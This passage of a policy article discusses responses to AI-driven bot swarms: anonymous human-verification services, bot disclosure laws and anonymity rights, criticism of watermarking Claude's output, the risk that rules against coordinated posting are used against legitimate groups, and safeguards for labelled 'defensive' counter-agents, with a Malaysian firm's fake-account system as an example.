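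They propose that a trusted service confirm that an account belongs to a human, while cryptography keeps the person's name from the platform and the public. Repeated checks would limit hijacking, and a small subscription fee would deter anyone who wants thousands of accounts. This would answer much of the objection if people can trust the service, but an Iranian activist may have good reason not to trust any organisation that knows who he is. The fee would also matter more to a poor user than to a government running a swarm.

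Disclosure laws raise a milder version of the same problem. In 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law that required names on campaign leaflets, and bot laws may face similar challenges. Defenders of bot laws can reply that "an AI wrote this" reveals much less than a name. But if a platform wrongly labels a human as a bot, that person may have to give up anonymity to prove otherwise. The technology blogger John Gruber, quoted by EU DisinfoLab, made a related complaint about Anthropic's plan to mark Claude's writing with hidden patterns. He called it "a perversion of writing" that could make prose worse and lead people to mistake human text for AI.

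Enforcement against coordinated posting can still be biased, although looking at coordination instead of content has the real advantage that it is meant to keep platforms and governments from deciding what is true. Trade unions, churches and campaign groups regularly ask their members to post the same message on the same day. A government that controls the definition of suspicious coordination could use it against all of them without ever calling a post false. Schroeder and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could become a political weapon, and they prefer financial pressure to enforcement that relies on officials' judgement.

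The researchers worry most about their own proposal to have labelled "defensive" agents answer a swarm with accurate information. A government could use such agents to drown out dissent or promote the people in power. They would allow the agents only against verified manipulation campaigns, with independent oversight, public criteria for what counts as manipulation, and clear labels on every message.

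The Malaysian case shows why those conditions matter. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri presented its system of fake accounts and artificial views as a defence against disinformation. It also sought a contract with Malaysia's national communications regulator, though Anthropic found no evidence that it got one.
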